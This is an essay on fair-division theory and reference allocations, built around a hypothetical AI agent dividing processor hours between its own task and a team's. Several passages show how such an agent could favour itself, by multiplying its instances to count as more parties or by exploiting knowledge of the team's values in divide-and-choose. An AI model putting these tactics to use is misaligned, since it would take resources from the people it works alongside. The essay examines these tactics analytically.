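# Hidden reference points in divide-and-choose, recusal and blinding

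## What a reference allocation is, and why some procedures seem not to need one

People often have to divide things they have a stake in. An heir who acts as executor splits an estate that includes her own portion. A department head sets a budget that covers his own department. An AI agent may assign computer time among jobs that include its own. Anyone who complains that such a decider took too much is comparing the division with another one that gives the decider less. That other division is the *reference allocation*, which people treat as neutral and use to judge whether a choice favoured whoever made it. It is also called a baseline or reference point.

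A choice is *self-favouring* if it gives the decider, or a party with ties to the decider, more than the reference allocation gives. The decider's motive doesn't matter. An executor who overpays herself through an arithmetic error has made a self-favouring choice, but one who tries to cheat and ends up with no more than the reference allocation gives her has not. Often several reference allocations are defensible, such as an equal split or the *status quo*, meaning the holdings or rules in force before the decision. When the choice is self-favouring under one of these but not another, people face the *baseline problem*, in which they can agree on every fact about what the decider did and still disagree about whether the decider favoured itself.

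### The compute case

Suppose an AI agent has to divide a month's processor hours between its own task and a team's task. The hours it may divide, some on fast machines and some on slow ones, are the *pool*. The whole pool is worth 100 points to each task. For the agent's task, the fast hours are worth 80 points and the slow hours 20. For the team's task, the fast hours are worth 40 and the slow hours 60. Value is proportional to the number of hours of each kind, so half the fast hours are worth 40 points to the agent's task.

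The agent's task now holds 30% of each kind of hour and the team's task holds 70%. The agent's holding is worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 30 points, and the team's is worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 70 points.

Now the agent reassigns the hours so that each task has half of each kind. Its own task gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 points, and the team's task also gets 50. Compared with an equal split, this choice is neutral. Compared with the status quo, it favours the agent by 20 points, and the team loses 20. A third possible reference is the division with the largest total. The fast hours do more for the agent's task and the slow hours do more for the team's, so this division gives all the fast hours to the agent (80 points) and all the slow hours to the team (60 points). Its total is 140 points, compared with 100 for both the equal split and the status quo. Measured from this reference, the agent's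 choice looks generous, because the agent gives up 30 points.

| Reference allocation | Worth to the agent's task | Verdict on a choice worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo (30% of each kind) | 30 | Self-favouring by 20 |
| Equal split (half of each kind) | 50 | Neutral |
| Largest total (all the fast hours) | 80 | 30 short of neutral |

There is a reason to choose each row. The team may have planned its month around 70% of the machines. Someone new to the dispute, with no reason to rank the two tasks, would probably start from halves. Whoever pays for the machines may want the most work out of them, although adding the two columns of points assumes that a point is worth the same on either task. The set-up stipulates this, but real tasks rarely guarantee it. We could not choose between the rows by measuring the processors more accurately.

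### Three procedures that seem to avoid the comparison

Given this difficulty, agreeing on a way to divide can seem easier than agreeing on the right division. Divide-and-choose, recusal and blinding all have this appeal, for slightly different reasons.

In *divide-and-choose*, one party, the cutter, sorts the pool into two piles. The other party, the chooser, takes whichever pile it prefers, and the cutter keeps the remaining one. Nobody has to name a fair division. The chooser picks first, so it cannot complain of getting the worse pile, and neither can a cutter who made two piles it would be equally content to keep. In *The Simpler, the Better*, the psychologists Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin (2011) describe the result as *envy-free*, which means that neither party values the other's share above its own. Each party compares the shares using its own values, so the method seems to need no outside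 standard. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin also note that the method suits only two parties and a divisible good, that a cutter can manipulate it, and that it can miss a division that would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

*Recusal* removes the interested party from the decision. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when that company comes to court, and a colleague hears the case. In the compute case, the agent would hand the decision to someone with no task in the queue. The reasoning is that only a chooser with a stake can make a self-favouring choice. Once the agent has stepped aside, it hasn't chosen the outcome, even if that outcome is the one that takes effect when nobody decides, so there seems to be nothing left to measure against a neutral division.

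With *blinding*, the interested party still decides, but does not know which share, candidate or text is its own. For example, examiners mark scripts that carry numbers instead of names. In the compute case, the agent would see two task descriptions labelled A and B, with the points for each, and would divide the hours before learning which task was its own. A decider that cannot identify its own share cannot tilt the division towards it, so an onlooker seems able to trust the result without first working out what an untilted division would be.

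In each case, the claim is that running the procedure properly is enough to show that its outcome is fair. Whether it is enough depends on why people count the procedure as fair, and political philosophers draw a well-known distinction between the possible reasons.

### Rawls on perfect and pure procedural justice

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) sorts procedures by whether a standard for the right outcome exists before anyone runs them. Under *perfect procedural justice*, there is such a standard and the procedure is sure to meet it. Under *imperfect procedural justice*, there is a standard but no sure way of meeting it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial. The right outcome is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but even a carefully conducted trial sometimes convicts the innocent. Under *pure procedural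 justice*, there is no independent standard, and a fair procedure makes its outcome fair, whatever that outcome is.

Someone who hopes to do without a reference allocation would want pure procedural justice, but Rawls uses cake-cutting as his example of the perfect kind. One of a group of men cuts a cake and takes the last piece after the others have chosen. He cuts equal pieces because that secures him the largest piece he can hope for. Rawls mentions two of the assumptions behind this, that the man can cut equally and that he wants as much cake as he can get. He states a more important one at the start of the example, "assuming that the fair division is an equal one".

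Rawls can call cutting and choosing a perfect procedure only because he already has a standard, the equal split, and the procedure reliably reaches it. If one of the men had baked the cake, or another had not eaten for two days, the procedure would still produce equal pieces, but people who believed the baker or the hungry man should have more would say it reliably gave the wrong result. The compute case has the same structure. If the cutter halves both kinds of hour, divide-and-choose raises the agent's task from 30 points to 50. Somebody who thinks the equal split is neutral will conclude that the procedure worked, while somebody who starts from present holdings will see a transfer of 20 points from the team.

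Equality is plausible for the cake because nobody in the story has a prior claim to it. A few pages later, Rawls calls this kind of problem *allocative justice*, in which a given stock of goods is divided among definite people with known desires and no earlier claims on the stock. He thinks it natural to share such goods according to desire and need, or even to seek the greatest net satisfaction, "unless equality is preferred". The greatest net satisfaction is the utilitarian standard, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. So even without prior claims, there are two possible reference allocations. The team's 70% may well amount to a prior claim, which would add a third.

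Rawls's own example of pure procedural justice, gambling, suggests how hard it would be to defend divide-and-choose as the same kind of procedure, dropping the equal split and accepting whatever division results. If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair, or at least not unfair, whoever has won. The bets must be voluntary, nobody may cheat, and each bet must have an expected gain of zero. But that gain is measured against what the gambler held before the bet, so the definition of a fair bet already relies on present holdings as a reference point.

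For example, suppose a coin toss in the compute case moves 10% of every kind of hour from the losing task to the winning one. The agent's task ends with 40 points or 20, an average of 30. That average is the status quo, so the toss is a fair bet in Rawls's sense. If the toss is for the whole pool instead, the agent's task ends with 100 points or nothing. The average is then 50, the same as under the equal split and 20 points better for the agent than a fair bet. Both tosses use an unbiased coin, but choosing what to stake means choosing between the top two rows of the table above.

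Rawls acknowledges this dependence. He writes that pure procedural justice requires fair background conditions, which for a whole society means just institutions. He also requires that people actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution could have come from a series of fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't justify a distribution. An agent that took 50 points on its own authority could not defend itself by pointing out that a fair lottery might have given it as much.

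Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin provide some evidence about which standard people use once a procedure has finished. They had 39 pairs of students divide six $10 gift certificates. Each student first rated all 64 possible divisions for fairness and for satisfaction. The pairs then ran seven procedures, including divide-and-choose, plain turn-taking and four methods that mathematicians had designed to be both envy-free and efficient (a division is efficient if no change can make one party better off without making the other worse off). After each procedure, the students rated the division it had produced. Turn-taking, which has no mathematical guarantees, produced the divisions that students rated fairest on average, although the researchers had expected the procedures with guarantees to do best. Running any of the procedures made students more satisfied with the result, but running divide-and-choose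 did not make its result seem fairer to them.

The researchers then looked at which features of a division predicted its ratings. The strongest predictor of fairness was what they call object equality, which, judging by the name, means three certificates each. It had a regression coefficient of 0.39. Envy-freeness had a coefficient of 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and efficiency had one of −0.28, meaning that more efficient divisions were rated less fair. This suggests that the students already had a reference allocation, an equal number of certificates each, and that the formal properties of the procedures did not change it. Counting was easy in this experiment because every certificate had the same face value. There is no such obvious way to count fast and slow processor hours, so people dividing them might use a different reference allocation.

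### Whether the status quo is neutral

People are most likely to fall back on what everyone already has. This status quo takes effect when nobody acts, so it is easy to mistake for the absence of a standard. An equal split is easier to recognize as a standard because someone has to propose it. The best-known argument against treating the status quo as the absence of a standard comes from American constitutional law.

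Sunstein (1993), in *The Partial Constitution*, argues that contemporary constitutional law treats existing arrangements as neutral and any departure from them as partisan. He calls this "status quo neutrality", and the arrangements he has in mind include property, income, legal entitlements and even people's preferences. West (1994) sets out the reasoning in *The Constitution of Reasons*, a review of the book. The state makes and enforces the legal rules of property, contract and civil wrongs, and markets could not exist without them. What people hold as a result of market dealings is therefore partly the state's doing, and a legislature that leaves holdings alone is keeping one legal arrangement in force when it could have had another. Sunstein still wants government to be neutral, in the sense of having public-regarding reasons for what it does. He denies that deference to present holdings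 meets that test, so a decision to leave them alone needs such reasons too.

Sunstein had applied this argument to the Supreme Court's history in a 1987 article, "Lochner's Legacy". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905) the Court struck down a state law that limited bakers' working hours, and over the next three decades it struck down other labour laws, including minimum-wage laws. In Sunstein's reading, the justices erred by treating the market under judge-made common law as part of nature. They used that market as their baseline, so a law that shifted money from employers to workers looked like a departure from it.

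The legal historian Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, replies that this is bad history. He calls three of the article's claims demonstrably incorrect: that the Court of that era thought the common law natural, that it sought to protect a "natural" distribution of wealth against redistribution, and that it later abandoned *Lochner* because it recognized its mistake about baselines. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, conceded that his article "was not a work of legal history" and called Bernstein's an extremely valuable addition. He still defended one historical point, that the Court's narrow view of the states' power to regulate was closely connected with its use of common-law baselines to question legislation. The history remains in dispute. *"De-habilitating" Lochner*, a later response to Bernstein on a legal blog, argues that the Court kept to a strongly anti-redistributionist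 line even after the country adopted an income-tax amendment in 1913.

The three claims Bernstein disputes are all about what judges believed and why they changed course. If he is right about all three, Sunstein loses his account of the *Lochner* era and his best illustration. Sunstein could still argue that present holdings rest on rules that people made and maintain, and that using those holdings as a baseline needs a justification, because neither point depends on what the justices thought in 1905. Bernstein himself later praised Sunstein's article as legal theory while denying that it was serious history.

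The part of Sunstein's argument that survives is more modest than his rhetoric suggests, because his own book gives good reasons for keeping the status quo. As Bennett points out in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, another 1994 review, Sunstein defends existing property on the grounds that secure holdings let people plan and invest and give them some independence from the state. Bennett complains that Sunstein never says what counts as a sufficient reason. He notes that if reason gave a single answer, it would make no difference whether one started from private property or from a common pool, but he doubts that reason gives one. He also worries that if officials reopen the question with every new measure, the adjustments could together destroy the security that made holdings worth protecting, even if no single one does much harm.

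Sunstein's argument removes the status quo's privilege without favouring the equal split, so the status quo needs a justification like any other candidate. In the compute case, somebody set the agent's share at 30%, and somebody with the power to change it leaves it there each month. The case for keeping it is strong if the team has booked its work around the other 70%, but much weaker if the figure dates from a project that ended in the spring, even though the points in the table are the same either way.

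## What has to be fixed before any procedure starts

Before anyone can use divide-and-choose, recusal or blinding, somebody has to decide what is in the pool, who the parties are, how strong each party's claim is and how to measure what each one gets. People often make these choices without noticing. In the compute case, each choice can change the agent's result by tens of points, even if everyone follows the procedure perfectly.

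### The pool and the fallback

So far the agent has been free to reassign every processor hour in the month. Now suppose that whoever runs the machines protects the hours each side already holds for the first half of the month. The agent's task keeps 15% of each kind of hour, the team's task keeps 35%, and the remaining 50% goes into the pool. An equal split of the pool gives each side another 25%, so the agent's task ends up with 40 points and the team's with 60. Each got 50 when every hour was in the pool. If every existing holding were protected, the pool would be empty and the result would be the status quo of 30 and 70.

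If the rules protect a fraction *p* of existing holdings and split the remaining pool equally, the agent's task gets 50 − 20*p* points. Choosing how much to protect therefore means choosing a point between the equal split and the status quo, the two reference allocations in dispute. Because the pool is split equally, a team that ends up with less than its old 70 points can object only to which hours went into the pool.

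Thomson (2006), in *Children crying at birthday parties. Why?*, studies such a problem in two versions. In one, children divide a round cake into slices, or vendors divide a road around a lake into territories, and nobody starts with anything. In the other, each party already has a slice or a stretch of road, and they look for a better division that takes those holdings into account. Thomson also has to specify what a share may look like. He allows each party a single unbroken slice, which suits police patrols around a lake but would be too strict for some other goods. For some preferences, no division under that restriction is both efficient and envy-free, so a parent who insists on efficiency will leave some child preferring another's slice. A similar restriction would matter in the compute case if a task needed its fast hours in one continuous block.

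Even when every hour is in the pool, present holdings can affect the result as a *fallback*, meaning what each party gets if the two fail to agree. Economists call the pair of fallbacks the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should settle on the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. For a fixed sum of money *M* and fallbacks *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first bargainer's share *x* maximizes

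(*x* − *d*₁)(*M* − *x* − *d*₂).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *x* = ½(*M* + *d*₁ − *d*₂). Each bargainer gets their own fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted. If two people divide £10 and have fallbacks of £4 and £1, they get £6.50 and £3.50. If neither has a fallback, they get £5 each. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) point out in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that one more pound of fallback adds 50p to a bargainer's own share and takes 50p from the other's. Every well-known solution of this type, not just Nash's, gives that result for risk-neutral bargainers dividing a fixed sum.

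The same method works in the compute case, although the two tasks' points don't add up to a fixed sum. While the team's task holds all the slow hours, it loses half a point for each point the agent's task gains. If the agent's task has *u* points, with *u* no higher than 80, the team's task has 100 − *u*/2. If the machines stand idle when the two sides fail to agree, both fallbacks are zero, and the product *u*(100 − *u*/2) rises until the agent's task has all the fast hours. Beyond that, the agent's task could gain only slow hours, and the team's task would lose three points for each point the agent's task gained, so the product would fall. The method therefore gives 80 points to the agent's task and 60 to the team's.

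Suppose instead that present holdings stay in force when talks fail. The fallbacks are then 30 and 70, and the product becomes (*u* − 30)(30 − *u*/2). It is largest at *u* = 45, which gives the team's task 77.5. The agent's task loses 35 points because the rule for failed talks has changed, even though the talks succeed and neither side's values have changed. The formula also gives a fallback the same weight whether a party worked for it, inherited it or got it by accident.

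### Equal and unequal claims

A division is *proportional* if each of *n* parties gets at least 1/*n* of the pool by its own valuation. This definition includes the assumption that all parties have equal claims. When claims are unequal, mathematicians replace 1/*n* with a separate fraction for each party, and these fractions add up to one.

Suppose the team is entitled to 70% of the pool because it paid 70% of the bill. A division then has to give the team's task at least 70 points and the agent's task at least 30. The agent's choice gives each task 50 points, which passes under equal claims but leaves the team 20 points short. Even the division with the largest total, which gives the agent's task 80 points and the team's task 60, leaves the team 10 points short.

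A variant of divide-and-choose can meet these claims. The agent sorts the hours into ten piles that are worth 10 points each to its own task, the team takes any seven, and the agent keeps the other three. The agent gets 30 points whichever piles the team takes, and the team can get at least 70, because its seven best piles can't be worth less to it than seven average ones.

The agent might, for example, put an eighth of the fast hours in each of eight piles and half the slow hours in each of the other two. To the team, the slow piles are worth 30 points each and the fast ones 5. It takes both slow piles and five fast ones, for 85 points. If the agent makes ten identical piles instead, the team gets exactly 70. Either way, neither the cutting nor the choosing supplies the number seven. Somebody has to take that from the payment record, and somebody who thought the claims equal would have said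 five. (More awkward fractions need more piles. Entitlements of 8/13 and 5/13 would take thirteen.)

A party that pays 70% of the bill isn't necessarily entitled to 70% of the proceeds. *When Norms are Abandoned* (Pham, Jiang and Kamijo, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares three rules for two people who pay into a shared pot that then grows. Equal division gives each person half of the pot. Equal gain returns each person's contribution and splits the rest equally. Proportional division splits the pot in the ratio of the contributions. In the paper's example, one person contributes 400, the other contributes 100, and the pot grows to 2,000.

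| Rule | Person who paid 400 | Person who paid 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal gain | 1,150 | 850 |
| Proportional division | 1,600 | 400 |

The person who paid 80% ends up with 50%, 57.5% or 80% of the pot. Nash's formula also gives equal gain if each person would get their contribution back when talks fail. An entitlement of 70% for the team assumes the bottom row, but the agent could accept the whole payment record and still argue for one of the other rows.

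### Who counts as a party

An equal split per head depends on how many parties are counted. The compute case has two tasks, so each gets half. If the agent runs as three separate instances and each of them counts, there are four parties. Each gets a quarter of the hours, so the agent's task receives 75 points in all. If the agent counts once and the team's five members count separately, the agent's task gets a sixth, or about 17 points.

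Dividing an estate has long raised the same difficulty. Suppose a widow had two children, one of whom died before her and left three children. Under a *per stirpes* rule, which counts branches of the family, the surviving child inherits half and each grandchild a sixth. Under a *per capita* rule, which counts people, each of the four inherits a quarter. If the surviving child is also the executor, she inherits twice as much under the *per stirpes* rule, and she could describe either rule as treating everybody equally.

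Counting people has some appeal for an estate, because each grandchild has a separate life to pay for. It is harder to defend for three instances that work on one task and pool their results, since any hours they receive serve the same purpose. An agent may also be able to start new instances easily, whereas a family grows slowly. If an agent runs *k* instances against one team, dividing per head gives the instances *k*/(*k* + 1) of the hours, so nine instances would get 90% without breaking any rule about how to cut or choose.

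The number of parties and the size of their claims are partly interchangeable. In an equal split with one other party, counting the agent three times gives it the same share as counting it once with a 75% entitlement. Anyone who wants to raise a party's share can therefore argue for a larger claim or a longer list of parties. The second argument may attract less attention because it sounds like a question of fact.

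### The units

The compute case gives each task a total of 100 points for the whole pool. *Adjusted winner*, a procedure designed by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, also starts with a fixed total: each of two parties spreads 100 points over the items according to how much it wants them. Each item goes provisionally to the party that put more points on it. If one party is then ahead, it hands over items, or parts of items, until the totals are equal. It starts with the items whose two valuations are closest in ratio, so that it gives up as few points as possible for each point the other party gains.

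In the compute case, the agent's task starts with the fast hours (80 points) and the team's with the slow hours (60). The agent is ahead, so it gives the team a fraction *t* of the fast hours, chosen so that 80(1 − *t*) = 60 + 40*t*. This makes *t* one sixth and leaves both tasks with about 66.7 points. The division is efficient.

But the two totals are equal only because each party started with 100 points. Suppose the whole pool is worth twice as much money to the agent's task as to the team's. In money, the fast and slow hours are then worth 160 and 40 to the agent's task, and still 40 and 60 to the team's. The agent has to give up half of the fast hours to equalize money, which leaves each side with 80 units. In points, the agent's task now has 40 and the team's has 80. Both results divide value equally, and choosing between them depends on whether the pool as a whole should count equally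 for both parties.

Researchers make this choice too. In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, the economists Herreiner and Puppe (2007) asked students to divide goods fairly among imaginary people, and made each person's valuations add up to 100. They explain in a footnote that they wanted "a kind of ex-ante symmetry", with the full set of goods worth the same to everyone. Thomson describes it as tempting to treat the value each party puts on its own share as a measure of welfare, and then to require equal welfare for everyone.

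A common scale is defensible because it stops a party from winning more simply by reporting bigger numbers, and it gives everyone the same total to divide among the things they care about. But it also gives someone with a trivial interest in the whole pool as much weight as someone who urgently needs it.

Not every standard depends on the scale. Doubling all the agent's points doesn't change which of two piles it prefers, so it doesn't affect the test for envy or the half-share that divide-and-choose guarantees each party. Nash's solution doesn't change either, because doubling one party's gains doubles the product for every possible division. But the division with the largest total depends heavily on the scale. If a point on the agent's task is worth less than half a point on the team's, both kinds of hour add more to the total when spent on the team's task, so the agent's task should get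 nothing. If it is worth more than three points on the team's, the agent's task should get everything. The scale can matter just as much when a decider adds up points without knowing which task is its own.

### Dworkin's auction

In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a procedure that avoids comparing one person's welfare with another's, and he was unusually explicit about what he had to fix first. In his example, shipwrecked people land on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources. They accept that nobody has a prior claim to these resources and that they should divide them equally. Dworkin then uses an envy test, which checks whether anyone prefers another person's bundle of resources to their own.

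Dworkin saw that passing the envy test isn't enough. In his example, the person in charge of the division trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then hands out identical bundles. Nobody envies anybody else's bundle, but the choice of goods favoured some tastes before the division began, so a person who hates eggs and claret could reasonably say she was treated worse than the people who like them.

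Dworkin's answer is an auction in which everyone gets the same number of clamshells, which have no use except as money. An auctioneer proposes prices and adjusts them until every lot has a buyer, and anyone can ask for the lots to be divided differently. When the bidding ends, nobody envies anyone else, because each person could have bought any other person's bundle with the same number of clamshells and chose not to.

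In the compute case, if the agent and the team each start with 100 tokens, the agent spends all of its tokens on the fast hours and the team spends all of its on the slow ones. The agent gets 80 points and the team gets 60. If the same 200 tokens are instead divided in proportion to payment, the agent starts with 60 and the team with 140. The price of the fast hours then settles at 80 tokens and that of the slow hours at 120. The agent can buy three quarters of the fast hours, worth 60 points to its task, so it loses 20 points because it started with fewer tokens. The team buys everything else, worth 70 points.

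Extra parties matter less here than in an equal split. If three instances of the agent get 100 tokens each, they bid the price of the fast hours up to 300 and still get only those hours, because slow hours remain poor value for them. Nine instances would buy all the fast hours and half the slow ones, leaving the team's task with 30 points. So a hidden choice sometimes doesn't change the result, but one has to work through the numbers to find out.

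Equal clamshells express equal claims, as Dworkin acknowledges. He offers the auction as an account of what an equal division of resources is, not as an argument to persuade someone who rejects equality. In a 1987 article, he added that bidders need to know their liberties before they can bid. A stretch of beach is worth more to someone who may build on it than to someone who may only walk there, so the auction needs a background of permissions and prohibitions, and different backgrounds would lead to different prices. Dworkin argued for a strong presumption in favour of freedom to use what one buys, limited by such things as other people's security. He defended this substantive view about liberty separately because the auction could not produce it.

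### Where people's own references come from

If procedures can't supply these starting points, people have to. Experiments suggest that people often look to equality first.

Herreiner and Puppe had concluded from earlier laboratory bargaining that people first work out an "egalitarian reference distribution", then move to a division that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, provided it doesn't create too much inequality. In their questionnaire study, 267 students at the University of Bonn answered hypothetical problems, mostly as impartial arbiters. In the simplest problem, two people valued good A at 49 and 47, good B at 46 and 48, and good C at 5 each. The students could throw goods away, and 70.4% of them discarded C, leaving payoffs of 49 and 48. Only 23.2% gave C to the second person, although this raised that person's payoff to 53 and left the other's at 49.

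The students did accept some inequality when the gains were larger and more evenly spread. In a three-person problem, half of them chose payoffs of 52, 48 and 51, while 9.3% chose an equal 45 each. When the alternative to 45 each was 48, 60 and 52, the equal division was slightly more popular (32.6% against 28.1%). This fits the idea that equality is a reference point people depart from only under certain conditions. But the students could see what was equal only because the researchers had put everyone's values on the same scale. When bargainers in the earlier experiments knew only how each person ranked the bundles, they tended to compare ranks instead.

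These students had no money at stake, which may have made it easier to throw things away. Galeotti et al. (2018) studied pairs who negotiated for themselves when equal earnings meant lower total earnings. Pham and colleagues' summary of the literature lists waste as one of the few conditions under which other solutions prevail over an equal division, and cites work by the same researchers.

People also form reference points from past experience. In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky ran three experiments with 444 subjects. In the main one, subjects first spent 15 rounds in a market where they divided 100 chips. In some markets, two proposers competed to have one responder accept an offer, which drove offers up. In others, two responders competed for one proposer's offer, which drove offers down. Everyone then played 15 rounds in pairs without competition. The proposer made an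 offer, the responder stated the fewest chips they would accept, and both got nothing if the offer was lower than that.

Responders from the markets with generous offers at first demanded 36% more than responders from the other markets, and about half of this gap remained after 15 rounds. The competition was over and had no bearing on the new game, so the old terms seem to have become part of what responders thought they should get. Herz and Taubinsky note that another explanation fits the data about as well: experience changes how much people care about unfairness rather than what they regard as fair. They also attribute more than half of the effect to the offers people had observed rather than to what they had earned. If that carries over to other settings, a team that has watched other teams receive 70% of the machines may come to see 70% as normal even if it has never had that share.

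Another influence is whether people think they have earned their position. Anbarci and Feltovich had subjects bargain over £10, with fallbacks that depended on how many strings of letters each had encoded in five minutes. According to the formula above, raising one's own fallback by a pound and lowering the other person's by a pound should raise one's share by a pound. In their earlier experiment with random fallbacks, the response was only 40% to 60% of that. Subjects who earned their fallbacks were still drawn to an equal split. They responded as strongly as the theory predicts only when they could exchange offers freely and one of them had a fallback of more than £5, so that agreeing to half meant losing money.

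That experiment had no comparison group with random fallbacks. Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, included one by having some subjects do the task and then assigning their fallbacks at random. People responded more to their bargaining position when they had earned it. Pham and colleagues report that equal splits are a strong focal point in studies with random positions, while other divisions prevail in studies where people earn their positions. This contrast is only a tendency. A 1985 experiment that Anbarci and Feltovich describe found that earning a favoured position mattered less than being told clearly that using it was acceptable.

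People who have earned their positions also disagree about what should replace the equal split. Pham and colleagues had 114 students choose one of the three rules in the table above before doing the task that determined their contributions. Equal gain got 40% of the choices, proportional division 35% and equal division 25%. Later, when two students who had picked the same rule met, either could drop it and bargain. In all 20 pairs that abandoned equal division, the larger contributor wanted to drop it. In 42 of the 43 pairs that abandoned proportional division, the smaller contributor did. Larger contributors gave up equal gain about as often as smaller ones, 23 compared with 21. Across all three rules, students kept to their choice about three quarters of the time.

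People can stay attached to a claim after it becomes impossible to honour. Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, found that such claims affected opening offers, concessions, how long bargaining took and whether it ended in agreement. If half the processors in the compute case broke down, the team could no longer have the hours it had booked, but it would probably still open by asking for most of what was left.

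## Divide-and-choose: the equal split and the cutter's valuation

In the simplest version of the compute case, the pool contains every processor hour in the month, each task counts as one party, and each party scores the whole pool at 100 points. The agent cuts, splitting either kind of hour however it likes, and the team chooses. Neither step uses the 70% the team held before.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2022), in *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences*, trace the method to Abraham, who divided the land of Canaan and let Lot choose. They also find it in the buy-sell agreements that partners in real-estate companies sign, where one partner proposes two piles and the other picks one. One pile might be a property with an obligation to pay $1.5 million, and the other a different property with the right to receive $1.5 million.

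The rules of divide-and-choose don't require the cutter to make the piles equal. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) puts that instruction in parentheses, which it uses to mark a recommended strategy that is strictly speaking not part of the procedure. Some real schemes do require equality. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that wants to mine the seabed has to submit an area with room for two mining operations "of equal estimated commercial value". An international authority reserves one part, and the applicant mines the other. The treaty also specifies how to measure equality, whereas in ordinary divide-and-choose the cutter decides whether to aim for equal piles and whose values to measure them by.

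### The half-share guarantee

The usual guarantee needs two assumptions. Values must be *additive*, which means two lots of hours together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. The goods must also be finely divisible, so that the cutter can adjust the value of a pile by as little as it likes. Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013) state both assumptions in *An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division*. They also assume that every party assigns the same total value to the whole pool, as in the compute case.

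Suppose the cutter makes piles *X* and *Y*, and let *v* be the valuation of whichever party we are considering. Because the two piles use up the pool,

*v*(*X*) + *v*(*Y*) = 100.

The chooser's values for the two piles add up to 100, so at least one pile is worth 50 or more to it. The cutter can make two piles worth exactly 50 each by its own values, and then it gets 50 whichever one the chooser leaves. Each party can therefore secure half of the pool by its own valuation, whatever the other does and without knowing the other's values. With two parties and nothing left over, securing half is the same as avoiding envy, because a party that values its own share at 50 or more values the other share at 50 or less.

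The most either party can guarantee itself is half the total value, or 50 out of 100. However the cutter divides the goods, at least one pile is worth 50 or less to the cutter, and the chooser might leave that one. The chooser can't be sure of more than 50 either, because the cutter might make two identical piles.

An equal split of every good also gives each task 50 points. This match doesn't depend on the numbers, because half of every good is worth half of the total whenever value is proportional to quantity and adds up across goods. Divide-and-choose therefore guarantees each party exactly what the equal split would give it, even if neither has thought of splitting the hours equally.

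Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2019), in *Guarantees in Fair Division*, help to explain where the half comes from. They define a fair guarantee as a promise that depends only on a party's own valuation and the number of owners, not on who the party is. They show that with additive values, the best such promise to each of *n* parties is 1/*n* of the pool. With two parties, a promise of 55 points to each, whatever their values, would fail if the agent and the team valued everything identically, because their shares would have to total 110 points from a pool worth 100. Half is the best promise only among those made to both parties on the same terms. A promise of 30 points to the agent and 70 to the team would be feasible, but it would treat them differently because of who they are.

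The guarantee can fail when values aren't additive. Bogomolnaia and Moulin give an example with one unit each of two goods. One party can use the goods only together, in equal amounts, so it values a share at the smaller of the two amounts. The other party values a share at the larger. Half of each good is worth ½ to the party that needs both. But if the other party cuts, it can put each good in its own pile. The chooser then gets a pile worth nothing to it, while the cutter gets a share worth 1. In the compute case, the same could happen to a task that needed a fast hour to prepare every slow one. If the party that needs both goods cuts, it can guarantee itself ½ by halving each good.

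If the goods can't be divided, the cutter bears the risk. Suppose all the fast hours came in one block and all the slow hours in another. The agent could then only offer one pile it valued at 80 and another it valued at 20. The team would still get the better pile by its own values, but the agent would get the pile it valued at 80 only if the team preferred slow hours. A lottery can replace physical splitting, but the cutter then gets half only on average.

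### The honest cut

Suppose the agent follows the recommended strategy and makes two piles that are equally good for its own task. It puts five eighths of the fast hours in one pile and everything else in the other.

| Pile | Worth to the agent's task | Worth to the team's task |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 of the fast hours | 50 | 25 |
| 3/8 of the fast hours and all the slow hours | 50 | 75 |

The team takes the second pile. The agent's task gets 50 points, which is the value of an equal split, and the team's task gets 75, which is 25 more. Both tasks also do better than under the status quo of 30 and 70, although nobody intended this.

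The agent could have made other honest cuts. A pile with a fraction *p* of the fast hours and *q* of the slow ones is worth half of the pool to the agent's task whenever 80*p* + 20*q* = 50, which allows any *p* from 3/8 to 5/8. The agent gets 50 points from every such cut. At *p* = ½ the two piles are identical, and the team also gets 50 points from either. As *p* moves away from ½, the team's better pile improves steadily, reaching 75 points at either end of that range.

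Honest cutting therefore doesn't determine how much the team receives above its floor. An agent that wants to be helpful and knows what the team needs will offer the cut in the table, which is also the only efficient one (apart from the same cut with the piles exchanged). An agent that knows nothing about the team, or doesn't care, has no reason to avoid halving everything. If it does halve everything, neither side gets 25 points that the team could have had. In theoretical work, the pool is often a line that the cutter may cut only once, which removes the freedom to choose among honest cuts. In the compute case, the cutter may combine hours as it pleases.

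### The cut by an agent that knows the team's values

An agent that knows the team's values can do much better for itself. It puts all the fast hours and a sixth of the slow hours in the pile it wants to keep, and the remaining slow hours in the pile it wants the team to take.

| Pile | Worth to the agent's task | Worth to the team's task |
|---|---|---|
| All the fast hours and 1/6 of the slow hours | 83.3 | 50 |
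| 5/6 of the slow hours | 16.7 | 50 |

The team now values the two piles equally. If it breaks the tie in the agent's favour and takes the second pile, the agent's task gets 83.3 points and the team's gets 50. The agent can't improve on this, because the team can always take a pile it values at 50 or more, and 83.3 is the most the agent's task can get when the team's gets 50.

Brânzei and colleagues use the same tie-breaking assumption when they describe an equilibrium of the procedure, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. They point out that this equilibrium reverses the advantage, giving the chooser exactly half and the cutter generally more. The agent can avoid relying on a lucky tie by putting 85% of the slow hours in the team's pile, which makes that pile worth 51 to the team and the other worth 49. The agent then gets 83 points, only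 a third of a point less than it would get if the tie went its way.

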